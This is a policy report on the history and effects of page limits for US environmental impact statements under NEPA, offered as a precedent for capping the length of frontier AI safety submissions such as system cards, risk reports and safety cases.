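# Page limits on US environmental impact statements as a precedent for capping frontier AI safety submissions

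## What an environmental impact statement is, and what a safety submission is

An environmental impact statement (EIS) is a report that a US federal agency must write before it takes or approves an action likely to have significant effects on the environment, such as licensing a pipeline or funding a highway. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, created this requirement. Many statements grew to hundreds of pages, and some to thousands. A 1978 federal regulation recommended a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for complex proposals, and Congress made those limits binding in 2023. Companies that build the most capable AI models now also write long documents, for regulators or the public, to explain why training or releasing a model is acceptably safe. The history of the EIS limits is relevant to anyone considering a cap on the length of these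 safety documents.

### What NEPA requires

One paragraph of NEPA sets out its central duty. When a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must produce a "detailed statement". The current text of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists five things the statement must cover: the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects; the harmful effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead; a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing; the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity; and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The agency must first consult other federal agencies that have legal authority over the effects or special expertise in them. It must then make the statement and the comments of the relevant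 federal, state and local agencies available to the public, the President and the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that NEPA created.

"Major federal action" includes much private business activity, because granting a company a federal permit is a federal decision. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100,000 actions a year that fall under NEPA (*Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, 2025).

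NEPA does not forbid environmentally harmful projects. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court held, in a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land, that the law does not require agencies to reduce the harms they find. It prevents "uninformed" decisions, but not unwise ones. An agency could publish a statement predicting that a dam will wipe out a river's salmon, approve the dam, and still satisfy NEPA, though another statute, such as the Endangered Species Act, might stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the law ensures that agencies consider significant effects before they proceed and that the public hears about them. It therefore works only if people read the statements. If officials do not absorb a statement and outsiders cannot get through it, the agency has still met its legal duty, but the statement has accomplished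 little else.

### Three levels of review

Agencies do not write an environmental impact statement for most federal actions. They choose among three levels of review according to how significant they expect the effects to be.

The lightest level is the categorical exclusion. An agency lists types of action that it has already determined do not normally have significant effects, and it writes no further environmental document for a listed action unless something unusual about the site or project calls for one. The next level is the environmental assessment (EA), a short public document for actions whose effects the agency does not expect to be significant, or whose significance it does not know. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or concludes that the effects may well be significant and writes an EIS, the third and by far the most demanding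 level.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that, historically, 95% or more of federal actions have gone through as exclusions, about 4% have needed an EA, and 1% or less have needed an EIS. The debate over the length of EISs therefore concerns a small share of federal decisions, but they are the ones that agencies expect to have serious effects.

### From notice to decision

For most of NEPA's history an EIS followed a sequence that CEQ laid down in 1978, in its *Regulations For Implementing The Procedural Provisions Of The National Environmental Policy Act* (1978):

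1. **Notice of intent.** The lead agency announces in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, that it will prepare a statement.
2. **Scoping.** The agency invites other agencies, affected tribes, the project's proponent and its likely opponents to help settle which issues deserve analysis in depth. It drops the others with a brief explanation. At this stage it may also set a page limit for the particular document.
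3. **Draft statement.** The agency publishes a draft and requests comments from expert federal agencies, state and local environmental agencies, tribes whose reservations the project may affect, the applicant and the general public.
4. **Final statement.** The agency responds to the comments. It may change the proposal, add or improve analysis, correct facts, or explain why a comment calls for nothing more. It also has to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft did not adequately cover.
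5. **Record of decision.** A concise public document states what the agency decided, which alternatives it considered, which of them was best for the environment, and whether the agency adopted all practicable means of avoiding harm. Until the agency issues this record, no one may take a step on the project that would damage the environment or narrow the choice of alternatives.

The same regulations recommended a standard format, with a summary near the front that normally runs to no more than 15 pages. The statement then sets out the purpose of the action, the alternatives (which CEQ called the "heart" of the document), the existing environment, and the consequences of each option. A list of preparers and any appendices follow.

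Parts of this sequence are now optional. CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations effective 11 April 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). Each agency now writes its own procedures and is free to ignore CEQ's template. According to Harvard Law School's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the procedures that agencies issued in mid-2025 generally make publishing a draft statement optional and reduce the opportunities for public comment. The statute still requires a request for comment in the notice of intent, but that request goes out before anyone has written a statement, so the public can suggest what the agency should study and may get no chance to criticise the result before it is final.

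### Who writes the statement

The lead agency is responsible for the statement, but its own staff may write little of it. Other agencies with relevant expertise can contribute sections, and state agencies can prepare statements for some programmes funded by federal grants. Consulting firms do much of the drafting under contract, so the 1978 regulations required each statement to list the names and qualifications of the people primarily responsible for it.

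Since 2023 the law has also directed lead agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor, the company or public body that wants the project, prepare the EIS itself under the agency's supervision. A sponsor-written EIS is the closest equivalent in environmental law to an AI developer's safety document, since in both cases the party that wants to go ahead supplies the analysis. The difference is that the agency, after evaluating the EIS independently, must take responsibility for its contents.

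### How courts review it

NEPA contains no general right to sue, so people who think a statement is inadequate normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. They must wait until the agency's decision is final. The judge works from the agency's own record and usually accepts its findings of fact. The legal test is whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way. In a NEPA case, that means asking whether it took a "hard look" at the consequences, considered alternatives, consulted the right people and explained itself reasonably. The judge may refuse to hear an objection that the challenger did not raise during the comment period.

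If the agency fails the test, the court can send the review back to be redone, cancel the decision (vacatur, the ordinary remedy), or, less often, order work to stop. So although NEPA doesn't forbid any project, it can delay one for a long time, until the agency repairs its analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of actions under NEPA have been litigated, but that opponents challenge a higher share of EISs than of the lighter documents.

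The Supreme Court loosened this review in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, by telling lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement covers and how much detail it contains. This may be a new standard or the old one restated, and the commentary in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left the question open. SCOTUSblog reported that in his majority opinion Justice Kavanaugh also blamed intrusive judges for making agencies write longer statements out of fear of lawsuits, though the Court is not the best authority on what made the statements longer.

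Congress may go further. The Senate voted 62 to 33 for a permitting bill on 19 November 2026. Before its last round of amendments, the bill would have given challengers 150 days to sue and generally stopped courts from cancelling approvals over NEPA violations, according to Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). The House had not acted by 2 December, when Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) called final passage uncertain.

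### The status of the 1978 limit

The 1978 page limit was set in a regulation, and CEQ declared its regulations "binding on all federal agencies". Under the regulation, the text of a final EIS "shall normally be less than 150 pages", and normally less than 300 for proposals of unusual scope or complexity. People often describe the limit as guidance, which is wrong about its form but close to right about its effect.

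The word "normally" weakened the limit. The sentence did not require an agency to get permission before treating its own case as abnormal, or to justify having done so. CEQ had no authority to enforce its regulations, and it said it did not intend a "trivial violation" of them to be grounds for a lawsuit. In practice this was a recommended limit, which agencies could exceed without permission or penalty. The 2023 statute instead uses "shall not exceed", which makes the limit binding in the sense that the law forbids a longer document, whether or not anyone enforces it.

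### What a safety submission is

A safety submission is any document in which an AI developer explains to a regulator, an auditor or the public why training or deploying a model is acceptably safe. This report covers submissions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Three types are common.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. It describes the tests the developer ran, their results, the risks found and the safeguards put in place. It is mostly descriptive and covers a particular release.

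A risk report describes how the developer's models could contribute to serious harm, how likely the developer thinks that is, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It may cover several models, including ones that only the developer's staff use.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The author begins with a top-level claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each.

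A system card, a risk report and a safety case would use the same test result differently. Suppose a developer finds that its model correctly answers 40% of a set of hard questions about dangerous viruses. The system card gives the score, describes the test and perhaps compares the score with an earlier model's. The risk report uses the score to help estimate how much the model would add to what a malicious person could already do. The safety case uses the score to support a specific claim, such as that the model cannot take a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. The author has to state the assumptions that connect the score to the claim, such as that the questions resemble the real task, so a sceptical reader can challenge them.

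Developers do not keep strictly to these categories. A system card may contain long arguments about risk, and a careful risk report can come close to being a safety case. The distinction still matters for a length limit, because cutting fifty pages of test results from a system card does a different kind of damage from cutting one step from an argument.

### The shared problem

Both kinds of document exist partly so that people outside the organisation can check a decision, and both can be too long for those people to check. If a county has one planner and 45 days to comment on a 1,000-page draft EIS, she has to read more than 22 pages a day, including weekends, as well as write the comments. An outside researcher reading a system card of several hundred pages has a similar problem, but the model may already be on sale.

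In its 1978 regulations, CEQ told agencies to write statements that were "analytic rather than encyclopedic" and to avoid "amassing needless detail". It also allowed an agency with an unusually long statement to circulate only the summary to most recipients. In making this sensible provision, CEQ conceded that few people would read the whole statement.

A page limit is the obvious remedy and is easy to write down, but it helps the planner only if it lets her find and test the reasoning behind the decision in the days she has. The page count can fall by the same amount whether a document's authors cut padding, cut evidence, or move text into an appendix, so a lower count doesn't show whether the limit has helped her.

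## How long the statements became, and why

A 1,000-page draft like the planner's is long even for an environmental impact statement. Of the drafts that CEQ counted for 2013 to 2018, half had 397 pages or fewer, and three quarters had 621 or fewer. But even to finish a 397-page draft, she would have to read nearly nine pages a day for all 45 days. Whether a limit would help her depends on why the documents became this long.

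### Before the 1978 limit

Agencies were slow to take NEPA seriously. Four years later, the Council on Environmental Quality wrote in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1974) that most of them had at first held that the law did not cover their programmes, or that administrative staff could write a statement as a "finishing touch" when a project came up for final approval. These early statements were presumably short, but CEQ measured later growth by staff time rather than page count.

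The best-documented expansion happened at the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants. At first its statements concentrated on radiation. For other effects, such as the warm water a plant discharges into a river, the Commission accepted a certificate from the state or regional water agency. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant, a federal appeals court rejected this approach and told the Commission to weigh all the environmental effects itself. Before the ruling, the Commission had put about half a person-year of work into each NEPA review. Afterwards it put in two to five person-years, and within four months about 200 people were working on environmental reviews. It also had a backlog of 110 power plants and 10 other nuclear facilities that needed new or wider reviews.

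CEQ credited the reviews with many physical changes to the plants, including redesigned cooling systems and water intakes, new fish screens and rerouted transmission lines.

CEQ's own instructions added to the agencies' work. It revised its guidelines in April 1971, issued recommendations on the contents of statements in May 1972, and in August 1973 set out a detailed structure for the whole process that incorporated the main court decisions. By the mid-1970s, length and delay had become the usual complaints about NEPA.

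Two statements from 1976 illustrate the complaints. In March the Department of the Interior (1976) issued a statement on a proposed gas pipeline across Alaska's North Slope. It ran to more than 4,000 pages in nine volumes, including separate ones for Alaska, Canada and San Francisco. In April the Federal Power Commission issued a statement on a rival route, which ran to 1,500 pages in six volumes. Congress then asked CEQ whether the statements were good enough to support a choice of route.

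CEQ concluded in *Environmental Impacts of Proposed Alaska Gas Transportation Corridors* (1977) that the impact statements were legally sufficient but, "like many others", far too long, too repetitive and in many respects too detailed for the officials who had to choose a route. The writers tended to treat every issue as equally important. They buried the crucial analysis under technical material that belonged in an appendix or in files available on request, and they provided no short comparison of the routes. Despite running to more than 5,500 pages, the statements also had gaps, such as a weak account of what a pipeline would do to native communities in Canada. They were still of some use, because the route that CEQ came to prefer first appeared as an alternative in Interior's statement.

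The page limit followed in 1978. CEQ had already raised the idea of moving material into appendices when it complained about the Alaska statements, and much of the material later went there.

### What CEQ counted in 2020

In June 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) published a systematic page count, *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)*. It identified 761 actions with a final statement from those six years and a record of decision by June 2019, and obtained both the draft and final statements for 656 of them. It counted appendices separately. CEQ's fact sheet, *CEQ Report on Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013–2018)*, links the work to a 2017 executive order that told CEQ to modernise environmental review and set a two-year goal for major projects. CEQ therefore had a policy reason to draw attention to long documents, but it also released the underlying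 data for anyone to check.

| Pages | Mean | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft statement | 575 | 279 | 397 | 621 |
| Final statement | 661 | 286 | 447 | 748 |
| Appendices to draft | 584 | not given | 180 | not given |
| Appendices to final | 1,042 | not given | 423 | not given |

A final statement and its appendices averaged about 1,700 pages together, but a minority of very long documents raised the means well above the medians. The median main document was 447 pages long, and the median length of the appendices was 423 pages. People who say that these documents run to thousands of pages are describing the longest ones, or the appendices. Even so, few agencies kept the main document within the 1978 limit.

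The most extreme cases came from the First Responder Network Authority (FirstNet), a Department of Commerce body that oversees a wireless network for the emergency services. Its four final statements averaged 5,654 pages without appendices. They make up 0.6% of the sample but about 5% of its pages. Excluding them would lower the mean from 661 pages to about 630 for the remaining 652 statements but barely change the median, so the median is a better measure of a typical statement's length.

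Length also varied between agencies. The Forest Service wrote almost a quarter of the statements in the sample, and its median final statement had 365 pages. At the Bureau of Land Management, which also manages large areas of federal land, the median was 840 pages.

CEQ counted everything in the main document, including covers, summaries, tables of contents and, in many cases, public comments. For 2018 alone, it counted the text separately and found an average of 489 pages of text and 178 pages of other material. The 661-page figure therefore overstates how much analysis an agency wrote.

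Six years of data cannot show how much statements grew after the 1970s. An edition published a year earlier, with 88 fewer statements, gave a mean of 669 pages and a median of 445, so lengths were changing little by then. *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents* (Mattern, 2009) reports that CEQ's review of NEPA's first quarter century, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), cited clear evidence that environmental documents were growing longer year by year.

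### The evidence for each cause

CEQ's 2020 study lists several factors that may lengthen a statement, but CEQ says it did not try to measure their effects. The evidence for each factor has to come from other sources or from a closer reading of CEQ's figures, and it is uneven.

Public comments are the easiest cause to assess. CEQ attributes most of the growth between draft and final statements to comments and the agencies' replies. The average growth was 86 pages, or 15%, and the median was only 33 pages. Eighteen statements grew by more than 1,000 pages, and the only one from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration went from 694 pages to 2,497. But the average draft already had 575 pages before public comment, so comments account for at most about an eighth of the average final length. They probably add more to the appendices, which grew from an average of 584 pages to 1,042.

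Some of this variation comes only from where agencies put the comments they receive. Agencies print them as a chapter, an appendix or a separate volume, and CEQ counted them as part of the statement unless the agency had labelled them an appendix. Two agencies that received the same comments could therefore appear to have written statements of very different lengths.

Real complexity must explain a good part of the rest, though CEQ's data can't show how much. A project may have many alternatives, or be the first of its kind, so that the agency has no earlier analysis to cite. Other laws add material too. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, for example, combined its environmental statement on repairing the damage from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill with the restoration plan itself, which makes the statement longer without necessarily adding to the total paperwork. CEQ did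 not sort the statements by type of project, so the gap between the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management could reflect harder projects, different habits, or both. Even a complex project doesn't necessarily need all the pages it gets. The Alaska pipeline routes crossed two countries and raised difficult engineering questions, but CEQ still thought that much of the detail got in the way.

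CEQ suggests that a statement may run longer when several agencies have to base decisions on it, because it must contain what each of them needs, but offers no comparison between joint statements and others. Separate statements can also be worse. Interior and the Federal Power Commission tried and failed to write a joint statement on the Alaska pipelines, and the public got two long documents, neither of which compared all the routes properly. CEQ thought a single statement could have been shorter and far more helpful.

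The evidence against contractors is weaker still. CEQ mentions "contracting practices" in passing, as one of several possible reasons agencies differ, and it did not compare statements drafted by consultants with those drafted by agency staff. A firm that bills for its time has little reason to write less, but that is a guess about incentives. The industry does recognise the problem. Mattern, a consultant, cites an unpublished 2005 survey by the national associations of state highway officials and engineering companies, in which 78% of respondents saw a problem with the overall quality of environmental documents. Common complaints included excessive length, disjointed organisation and a failure to reach conclusions. A conference paper from two contractors, Labat-Anderson and Battelle, is titled *Achieving the 150-page environmental impact statement (and the 15-page environmental assessment)*.

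The remaining explanation, which lawyers tend to favour, is lawsuits. Losing a case over an omission can set an agency back years. Adding twenty pages on a doubtful topic takes far less time, so an official who cannot predict what a judge will want has good reason to add them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a legal advocacy group that wants shorter reviews, gives examples of rulings that agencies had to worry about. In 1982 a federal appeals court found a statement's descriptions of roadless areas too general, although they covered location, acreage, landform, ecosystem, the number of wildlife species and numerical scores for wildness. In 2017 another appeals court rejected a gas pipeline's statement because it lacked detailed estimates of carbon dioxide from power plants that other companies would build later.

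Courts have also faulted statements for being hard to understand. Mattern quotes a 2004 appeals court decision that documents are unacceptable if they are "indecipherable to the public", and a ruling from the same year that required the Army Corps of Engineers to explain a conclusion in plain English. Those rulings discourage jargon but not necessarily length, because explaining a technical point usually takes more words than stating it.

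Fear of lawsuits probably makes the statements longer, but there is very little evidence of how much. The jump in the Atomic Energy Commission's workload after 1971 is good evidence that courts can make reviews bigger. But the court in that case required the Commission to study effects it had been ignoring, which is different from the Commission padding its reviews out of fear. Fewer than 1% of NEPA actions are litigated, but even a small chance of losing years to a lawsuit may make officials cautious. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, describe a "considerable gap" in legal and empirical study of NEPA's effects after five decades. A useful test would compare statements for similar projects, some that the agency expected opponents to challenge and some that it did not, but CEQ's study has no such comparison.

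### Seven County and the motive to over-document

In May 2025 the Supreme Court tried to reduce that fear. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that seven Utah counties wanted to build to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. They needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railways. The Board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and produced a 3,600-page statement.

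A federal appeals court in Washington cancelled the approval anyway. It held that the Board had noted but not fully analysed two effects of the line, more oil drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, some 1,300 miles away. The Board replied that it had no authority over wells or refineries and did not know where the future wells would be. The statement's 3,600 pages had not protected the Board, because the judges objected to what was missing. Such rulings give agencies a reason to cover more topics in later statements.

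The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a ruling that could shorten statements. Courts must defer to an agency's choices about scope and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Under the ruling, an agency also need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells, which removes whole subjects from some statements. Even if a statement falls short, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project had it written more. If an omission is less likely to lose the case, and losing is less likely to stop the project, the agency has less reason to write the extra twenty pages.

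There are reasons to expect *Seven County* to have only a slow or partial effect. The Washington Legal Foundation, which welcomed the ruling, points out that the Supreme Court had already told lower courts in 2004 not to require analysis of effects that an agency cannot regulate, and that several of them kept requiring it. Agencies had also won every NEPA case in the Supreme Court before *Seven County*. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, counts eighteen Supreme Court decisions under NEPA, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. The statements grew long while agencies were winning in the Supreme Court, which suggests that officials were worried about the lower courts, where nearly all cases end.

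Lower courts may also read the ruling narrowly. Behimer and Courchesne, in *NEPA Without CEQ*, argue that the justices misapplied a 1983 precedent, which reserved the greatest deference for predictions "at the frontiers of science" and not for simple findings of fact. They do not know whether judges will be sympathetic to that distinction. An agency must still reasonably explain its decision, and a judge cannot easily defer to unwritten reasoning. The safest way to shorten a statement under the new rule is probably to replace a chapter on a topic with a paragraph explaining why the agency left the topic out. That would save many pages, but only if agency lawyers trust the courts to accept the paragraph.

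### Whether readers understood them

Very little of the research tests the officials for whom agencies write these statements. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe the theory behind environmental impact assessment, in which decision-makers receive information about a project's effects and then choose among alternatives. They report the objection that this theory ignores politics, and they quote Culhane, who found that the critical literature consistently showed statements failing the basic tests of such a rational process. His judgement concerns how agencies use the statements and does not show how many officials read them.

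In 1997 CEQ concluded that the statements often had plenty of raw data but lacked "meaning", by which it meant a clear comparison of the possible impacts. It had said much the same about the Alaska statements twenty years earlier.

Researchers have more often studied how well the public understands these documents, and the results are poor. McKie, in a paper for an impact assessment conference, cites at least half a dozen studies that found environmental assessments hard to understand, and argues that readable summaries would help regulators as well as citizens. A 1989 study of 23 federal land management plans found that they were written for people with three to six years of college.

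In Joliet, Illinois, where the state planned flood works on Hickory Creek, researchers gave 113 high school students three maps and the project description from the state's environmental impact statement, then tested them. According to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *Environmental Impact Statements Need To Be Made Easier To Decipher*, the students averaged 42% on basic facts (guessing would have produced 20%), 40% on the main points (33% by guessing) and 57.5% on the likely environmental effects (50% by guessing). Even the best readers did badly, although this statement was easier to read than most federal plans.

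The project description was one page long, so the students could not have been worn down by hundreds of pages they had not seen.

Sullivan, Kuo and Prabhu (1997), in *Communicating with Citizens*, then tried to improve the page. They randomly assigned 373 students, including the original 113, to one of three versions: the original, the original with "before" and "after" pictures of the creek, or an edited text with the same pictures. Following seven simple rules, the editor added an overview, wrote the headings as questions, replaced surveyors' station numbers with local landmarks, and explained technical terms where they came up, among other changes.

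| Average score | Basic facts | Main points | Environmental effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 42% | 40% | 57.5% |
| Original with pictures | 58% | 80% | 79% |
| Edited page with pictures | 81% | 89% | 83% |

The researchers had set 70% as the mark of adequate understanding. Pictures alone were enough to reach it on two of the three measures, and editing raised the score on basic facts, where technical language had done the most harm. With the edited version, students who read at or below the national average also reached the mark on all three measures. The editing cost $75 and the pictures less than $1,000, for a statement that had cost the state about $1 million.

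The experiment is limited because it tested teenagers taking a short quiz in school rather than residents deciding whether to oppose a project. Pictures help only when a project changes something people can see. Every edited copy had pictures, so the researchers could not measure the effect of editing alone. They also tested only one page, so their results do not show how much of a 400-page statement a citizen would finish or remember.

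The edited text was almost half a page longer than the original, mostly because of added explanations and bulleted lists. A page limit would have favoured the original, which the students did not understand.

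## Choosing between a recommended and a binding limit

A page limit can affect a document's quality only if its authors have some reason to keep to it. The limit on environmental impact statements has taken four main forms since 1978. The page counts have stayed almost the same, at 150 pages, or 300 for difficult proposals, but each new form changed how an agency could exceed them.

| Form | How an agency could exceed the limit | What became of it |
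|---|---|---|
| 1978 CEQ regulation | By treating its own case as abnormal | CEQ rewrote it in 2020 |
| 2017 Interior Department order | With an assistant secretary's approval | The next administration revoked it in 2021 |
| 2020 CEQ regulation | With a senior official's written approval, above 300 pages | CEQ replaced it in 2024 to match the statute |
| 2023 statute | No lawful way above 300 pages | Still in force |

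### The reasoning behind the 1978 limit

CEQ considered its early guidelines mandatory, but some agencies treated them as advice, and courts disagreed about how much weight to give them. In May 1977 President Carter ordered CEQ to issue regulations instead. He told Congress that he did not want impact statements "measured by the inch or weighed by the pound".

CEQ held public hearings the next month. Business, labour and environmental groups all testified that NEPA benefited the public but that its process had become needlessly cumbersome. An oil industry spokesperson adopted the Sierra Club president's entire presentation as his own. Many witnesses complained that the length of the statements made it hard to tell important information from trivial details.

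The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) explained its choice of a numerical limit in *Implementation of Procedural Provisions; Final Regulations* (1978). CEQ knew from its daily work that officials often neither read nor used bulky statements, and it reasoned that a document nobody reads "cannot achieve the purpose Congress set for it". It argued that 150 pages would normally be enough because judicial opinions and the option papers that departments write for their own decisions can treat complicated subjects briefly. CEQ offered no study of how long a good impact statement needed to be, and based the number on its own judgement and experience.

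CEQ received almost 500 written comments on the draft regulations, and many supported the page limit. Some critics thought 150 pages was too short for essential analysis, while others thought it was long enough to encourage padding. One commenter proposed a sliding scale. Another suggested counting words instead of pages, which CEQ rejected at the time but adopted 42 years later. Several asked CEQ only to recommend the limit. CEQ refused and kept it as a standard that agencies should "normally" meet, a word it used to give them latitude in unusual cases.

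Other commenters warned that judges hearing lawsuits might still expect an agency to include "the proverbial kitchen sink", whatever the regulations said about page limits. CEQ replied that it "trusts and intends" that this would not happen, but this gave agencies little assurance because CEQ would not be deciding the cases.

CEQ wrote firmer rules elsewhere in the same regulations, such as that the cover sheet of a statement "shall not exceed one page". An agency also had to set a time limit for its review if the company applying for a permit asked for one, but it could decide whether to set a page limit for a particular statement even if the applicant asked for one.

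### Whether agencies ignored it

The page count that CEQ published in 2020 exaggerates the failure of the 1978 limit. In that count, about 7% of final statements from 2013 to 2018 had 150 pages or fewer and 27% had 300 or fewer. Critics often say that the limit was ignored, and these figures are their usual evidence. However, the limit applied only to the core chapters (the purpose of the project, the alternatives, the existing environment and the consequences), and CEQ counted the whole main document.

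In its separate count of the core text for 2018, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) found that about 19% of statements were within 150 pages and 51% were within 300. Even these figures may be slightly low, because the count may include public comments and the agency's replies. The limit did not cover that material, but CEQ does not list it among what it took out.

Neither figure is a compliance rate, because the 300-page allowance was only for proposals of "unusual scope or complexity" and CEQ did not record which statements qualified. The share of statements that met the standard lies between 19%, if none of the 2018 proposals was unusual, and 51%, if all the statements between 150 and 300 pages concerned unusual proposals. An agency with a longer statement could still argue that its case was not a normal one.

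About half of the 2018 statements had a core text of 300 pages or fewer, so agencies did not simply ignore the limit. But the average core text was 489 pages, more than three times the ordinary limit, which shows that the limit did not restrain the longer statements. It may not have shortened the others either. The Forest Service, for example, might have written fairly short statements without any regulation, and there are no similar agencies without a limit to compare these agencies with.

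### Why the wording gave authors no reason to cut

Suppose an official is deciding whether to add a section on a topic that may not need covering. Leaving it out would raise the chance of losing a lawsuit by two percentage points, and losing would delay the project by two years. The section therefore saves about two weeks of expected delay (2% of 104 weeks). If it takes one week to write, she gains a week on average and should add it. A limit will change her decision only if the penalty for exceeding it outweighs that week.

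Under the 1978 regulation, an agency official could exceed the page limit without consequence, since she needed no one's permission and a lawsuit over length was unlikely. The Council on Environmental Quality had added its sentence about "trivial" violations because commenters feared that courts would cancel decisions over small departures from its rules. Even without that sentence, a challenger would have had to show that a limit on what agencies "normally" do applied to the particular statement.

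Few people would have wanted to sue over a statement's excessive length anyway. Opponents of a project look for topics that the agency left out. The company that wants the project may resent a long review, but once the statement is finished it has no interest in asking a judge to send it back.

By 2020 CEQ itself was calling the numbers "recommended page limits", which is what commenters had asked for in 1978 and CEQ had refused.

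### The Interior Department's approval requirement

The Interior Department made the first serious attempt to restrict extra pages. On 31 August 2017 its deputy secretary, David Bernhardt, issued an order covering the agencies that manage national parks, other federal land, dams and offshore drilling. Under the order, *Streamlining National Environmental Policy Act Reviews and Implementation of Executive Order 13807* (2017), a statement "shall not be more than 150 pages", or 300 for unusually complex projects, excluding appendices. To exceed the limit, a bureau needed approval from the responsible assistant secretary, one of the department's senior political appointees, who had to coordinate with the department's chief lawyer.

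The order applied only to statements that a bureau was leading and had not yet begun to draft. It also set a target of one year for finishing a statement and required approval for any timetable more than three months over the target. The order created no legal rights, so nobody outside the Interior Department could enforce it, and all the pressure to comply came from inside. An internal department plan for the Bureau of Land Management set out how staff should refer a statement to their superiors if it was going to exceed the page limit, as statements for land-use plans and major infrastructure projects might.

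In July 2020, the Interior Department's *Commonsense Reforms to Federal Reviews Key to Economic Prosperity* reported that, on average, the department's impact statements ran 850 pages and took five years before the order, and had since run 145 pages and taken a year and a half. According to The Hill's *BLM chief says he's thankful for speeding up environmental reviews*, William Pendley, the acting director of the Bureau of Land Management, wrote in a Thanksgiving message to staff that the bureau's average statement had fallen from 1,485 pages to 151.

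The officials' claims are probably overstated. In CEQ's data for 2013 to 2018, the bureau's final statements averaged 935 pages without appendices, far below Pendley's 1,485, and all 184 of Interior's statements averaged about 729, compared with the department's 850. The officials may have used different years or included appendices in the earlier averages, but neither explained the method. If the earlier averages included appendices and the later ones did not, much of the fall would come from the change in counting method. Neither official said how many statements the later averages covered or how many exceptions the assistant secretaries had approved.

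The later average is probably also skewed towards simple projects. Less than three years passed between the order and the department's announcement, so any statement that the bureaus started and finished under the order must have been fairly quick. The slow, complicated ones were still unfinished and would not yet have raised the average.

Even with those discounts, differences in counting alone can't easily explain a fall to about 150 pages. Both later averages are almost exactly at the ordinary limit, which suggests that bureaus were writing to it. The approval requirement probably shortened the main documents, though by much less than Interior claimed, and Interior's figures cannot show whether the analysis improved. David Hayes, a former deputy secretary of the department, doubted that it would. He told E&E News that "artificial page and time limits" had little to do with effective compliance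 (*Order Limits Most NEPA Studies To A Year, 150 Pages*, 2017).

Requiring approval for extra pages also gives power to whoever grants it. The Hill reported that Interior had centralised the review of these documents among its top staff, including the chief of staff and the deputy secretary, and that environmentalists wanted career experts to do the work instead. A political appointee who controls extra pages can refuse padding, but can also refuse a chapter that would embarrass the department.

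Not every department followed Interior's approach. In 2019 the Department of Transportation adopted an interim policy that its agencies "should" keep statements to 150 pages unless the proposal was unusually large or complex, which was close to the 1978 wording (Brasuell, 2019, *New U.S. DOT Policy Limits Page Length of Environmental Impact Statements*). The Interior order lasted less than four years. Deb Haaland, the next administration's Interior secretary, revoked it in April 2021 without needing anyone's consent.

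### The 2020 regulation

In January 2020 CEQ proposed to extend the idea to the whole government. Dourado and Smith (2020), of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, described the proposal as making the existing limits "bind unless overridden by a senior agency official". CEQ's final rule that July dropped the word "normally" from the limits. A statement had to be 150 pages or fewer, or 300 for a proposal of unusual scope or complexity, unless a senior official of the lead agency approved a longer one in writing and set a new limit for it.

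Many commenters opposed the change. The Environmental Protection Network (2020), a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, objected to "one-size-fits-all page counts". The Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2020) pointed out that the limits were far below the average length the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had reported, and called them arbitrary. According to CEQ (2020), others warned that agencies would rush their work or be unable to finish the necessary field studies in a short season.

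The comparison with average lengths is weaker than it looks because the averages come from statements finished between 2013 and 2018, when most agencies faced no consequences for exceeding the limit. They therefore show how much agencies chose to write rather than how much they needed to. About half of the 2018 statements kept their core text within 300 pages, although no government-wide rule held agencies accountable for longer ones. The point about complexity is stronger, but CEQ had allowed for it by letting officials approve exceptions.

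The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) argued that the length of a statement must be limited by how much detail a decision-maker can practically take in. The senior official was supposed to take personal responsibility for the quantity and quality of the analysis, and to approve a longer document only if it met the decision-maker's needs. But CEQ did not tell officials when to refuse. It wrote that because agencies make decisions differently, length "must ultimately remain within the discretion of the agency".

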